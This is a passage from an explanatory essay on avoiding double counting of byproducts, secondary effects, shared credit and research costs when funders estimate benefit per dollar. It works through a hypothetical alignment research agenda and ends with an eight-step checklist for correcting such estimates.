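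Accountants deal with byproducts in the ordinary sense, such as the sawdust a sawmill sells. The International Accounting Standards Board's *International Accounting Standard 2 Inventories* covers processes that make several products at once. When a firm can't tell which costs belong to which product, it must divide them on a rational and consistent basis, for example in proportion to sales value. For a minor byproduct, firms often instead estimate its selling price, less the cost of finishing and selling it, and subtract the result from the cost of the main product.

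A funder could treat the agenda's tool this way. Subtracting its value of 3.80 from the joint cost of 12 leaves a cost of 8.20, and the remaining benefit is 30.45, so the net value is still 22.25. An estimator who lowered the cost and also kept the 3.80 as a benefit would count the tool twice.

Subtracting byproducts from the cost instead of counting them as benefits raises the benefit per dollar from 34.25 / 12 = 2.85 to 30.45 / 8.20 = 3.71. A funder who ranks projects by this ratio therefore has to treat byproducts the same way for every applicant. Subtraction also works only when the byproducts are small. If the estimator subtracted all 14.25 of the failure branch, the agenda's cost would be −2.25 and the ratio would be meaningless.

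Dividing the cost in proportion to value has a different drawback. Success would be assigned 7.01 of the 12 and the byproducts 4.99, so both would return the same 2.85 per dollar. A funder could not use those ratios to decide whether any part of the project was worth dropping.

### Secondary effects and shared credit

Governments risk double counting when they assess secondary effects, the consequences of a project beyond its main purpose. The EPA tells analysts to include every effect on welfare, which works only if they also apply its adding-up condition. Without that condition, an analyst could count both faster journeys and the higher land prices they cause.

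The same rule applies to costs. In its tuberculosis estimate, Open Philanthropy divided the benefit by the $7 million cost of all the remaining work. Using only the $320,000 cost of the trial would have raised the estimated return from about 3,000 to 67,500.

For a grant to develop a cheap way of detecting lead in paint with a handheld device, Open Philanthropy split the credit instead. It gave the method's developers 10% of the credit for the resulting fall in lead exposure and left 90% for others, such as the regulators who would apply the method and the advocates who would push for it. It then claimed 80% of the developers' share, or 8% of the total, and divided that by the project's cost of about $350,000, which doesn't include the regulators' spending. Open Philanthropy calls the 10% speculative and considers anything from 5% to 20% plausible.

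Both treatments are consistent, because one compares the whole benefit with the whole cost and the other compares one party's share of the benefit with that party's own cost. Comparing the whole benefit with one party's cost also mixes the rules. If the invented agenda's funder divided 34.25 by its own 10 and ignored the fellowship's 2, the ratio would be 3.43 instead of 2.85, even though each benefit is counted only once.

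Open Philanthropy also divides credit between stages of the same work when it estimates the value of campaigns that persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. A company first makes a pledge, and campaigners then often have to press it to keep its word. When Open Philanthropy credits a group for a new pledge, it adjusts the credit, usually by 40–60%, to account for the work still to come. When it credits a group for progress on an existing pledge, it also adjusts the credit to leave some for whoever won the pledge. If the two shares add up to 100%, the estimates count the benefit to each hen only once. Funders could do the same for a concept and the research that builds on it if both estimators knew the split.

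### Research spending counted twice

Double counting can also make research look worse than it is. A common way to measure the return on research is to start with the growth of an industry's output and subtract the part that extra labour and capital explain:

Growth credited to research = output growth − (labour's share of costs × labour growth) − (capital's share of costs × capital growth)

In *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, a review of this literature, Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009) explain that research budgets pay for labour, equipment and materials. Unless the economist removes them, researchers' hours are counted as both labour and research.

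Suppose an industry's output grows by 5% a year, its production staff by 2% and its capital not at all, and labour accounts for 70% of costs. The growth credited to research is 5 − 0.7 × 2 = 3.6 percentage points. If the labour figure also includes a fast-growing research staff, it rises by 3% and the credit falls to 2.9 points.

Schankerman (1981), in *The effects of double-counting and expensing on the measured returns to R&D*, found that double-counting lowered the measured return by as much as 30% in American manufacturing after the Second World War. Firms also deducted research as an expense, which lowered it further. The return that economists had reported was therefore closer to an excess return, meaning what research earned beyond the normal return on ordinary capital.

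The later studies that Hall and colleagues review also found a downward bias. One found it mainly when comparing different firms, not when following the same firms over time, while three others found it both ways. Hall and colleagues add that the "excess return" reading isn't always correct when economists estimate the return by other methods.

Hall and colleagues also describe an overlap that makes the return on research look higher than it is. In studies of French manufacturers, the estimated effect of research on output fell by half once economists accounted for employees' qualifications. Firms that do more research also employ more highly qualified people, so part of the apparent return on research was a return on skill. An alignment funder who values an agenda by its results and then adds the value of its skilled staff may be making a similar mistake.

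In Schankerman's case a cost was counted twice, which lowered the return, whereas the total of 52 counts benefits twice. The agenda's estimator could also count a cost twice, by subtracting the fellowship's 2 once in the joint cost and again in a separate account of training. That would lower the net value from 22.25 to 20.25, which is far too little to offset an excess of 17.75, and the two errors would be equal only by chance.

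### Whether the error is large enough to matter

An estimator might accept all this and still decide not to check, because narrowing the range for the chance of success may seem a better use of the time. That chance could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10, which changes the agenda's benefit by about 31, more than the excess of 17.75.

This is sensible for projects far above a funder's threshold. Open Philanthropy put the return on the lead-paint grant at about 6,500, against a threshold of about 2,000. The careless total of 52 is about one and a half times the correct figure. If the lead-paint estimate were too high by the same factor, the true return would be about 4,300, still well above the threshold. The tuberculosis estimate of 3,000 would fall to about 2,000, which would put the decision in doubt.

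The invented agenda is also close to the funding threshold. If its funder requires a benefit of 3 per dollar, then with joint costs of 12 the agenda fails on the correct ratio of 2.85 but passes on the careless ratio of 52 / 12 = 4.33. The mistake does little harm here, because spending the 12 elsewhere at the funder's threshold would produce a benefit of 36, only 1.75 more than the agenda provides. A chance of success of 0.055 instead of 0.05 would have justified the grant.

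But the objection starts from our not knowing the chance of success, and not knowing it makes the error more harmful. The table shows the benefit per dollar at three values of that chance, with the estimator's other entries unchanged.

| Chance of success | Correct ratio | Careless ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.89 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 | 2.85 | 4.33 |
| 0.10 | 4.46 | 6.00 |

The decision depends on the chance of success when the funder uses the correct ratios, so the funder has a reason to find out more before paying. With the careless ratios, the agenda passes at every value in the range, and a pilot study would look worthless because no result could change the decision. If the true chance were 0.02, funding the agenda would lose 13.3 compared with spending the 12 elsewhere. Double counting therefore matters even when the chance of success is uncertain, because it hides how much the decision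 depends on that chance.

Errors in the chance of success can also cancel over many grants, unlike double counting of benefits. Suppose a funder backs ten agendas like this one, and bad guesses about the chance of success typically make each estimate too high or too low by 15. If the guesses are independent, the typical error in the total is 15 × √10, or about 47. Double counting adds 17.75 to each estimate, so it inflates the total by 177.5. Optimism about success wouldn't cancel either, but a funder could correct for it using past forecasts.

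A flat percentage cut doesn't fix a ranking distorted by double counting, and an applicant can make the error larger by describing the same byproducts differently. Suppose the agenda's tool consists of two programs, and the staff need both to raise the chance of success from 0.03 to 0.05. Losing either program would remove the whole 8, so an applicant could list each at 8. The careless total would rise from 52 to 60 and the ratio from 4.33 to 5, though the work would be the same. An agenda with no byproducts would get no increase and could drop in the ranking.

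### Checking an estimate line by line

The steps below reduce the careless total of 52 to 34.25. They apply when the value of success already includes the byproducts, as the value of 400 does for the invented agenda.

1. List everything the project needs, including budgets that other people control, and add up the costs. Here they are 10 + 2 = 12.
2. Describe what would happen without the project, and remove any benefit that would exist anyway. The tool's 4, the people's 6 and the concept's 5 already allow for this.
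3. Ask who uses each byproduct. If the project's own staff use it to reach the goal, delete that part of its value or lower the success line by the same amount. The tool's line falls from 12 to 4 and the total from 52 to 44. To test the result, set the value of success to zero. Any byproduct line that shrinks still contains part of the success.
4. Look for the same people, tools or results under another budget. Keep one entry, and make sure that the costs in step 1 include both budgets. Removing the second 6 for people lowers the total to 38.
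5. Look for later projects that have their own lines. Subtract from each of them any help that a byproduct's line already includes. Removing the concept's second 3 lowers the total to 35.
6. Multiply each remaining byproduct by the probability of failure. The 4, 6 and 5 become 3.80, 5.70 and 4.75, and the total becomes 34.25.
7. Calculate the total again by branch, without using the list. Here it is 20 + 14.25 = 34.25. If the two totals differ, look for a line that follows a different rule from the others. Agreement doesn't confirm the 0.05 or the 400, because both calculations use them.
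8. Compare the total with the joint cost from step 1. The agenda's net value is 22.25 and its benefit per dollar is 2.85.
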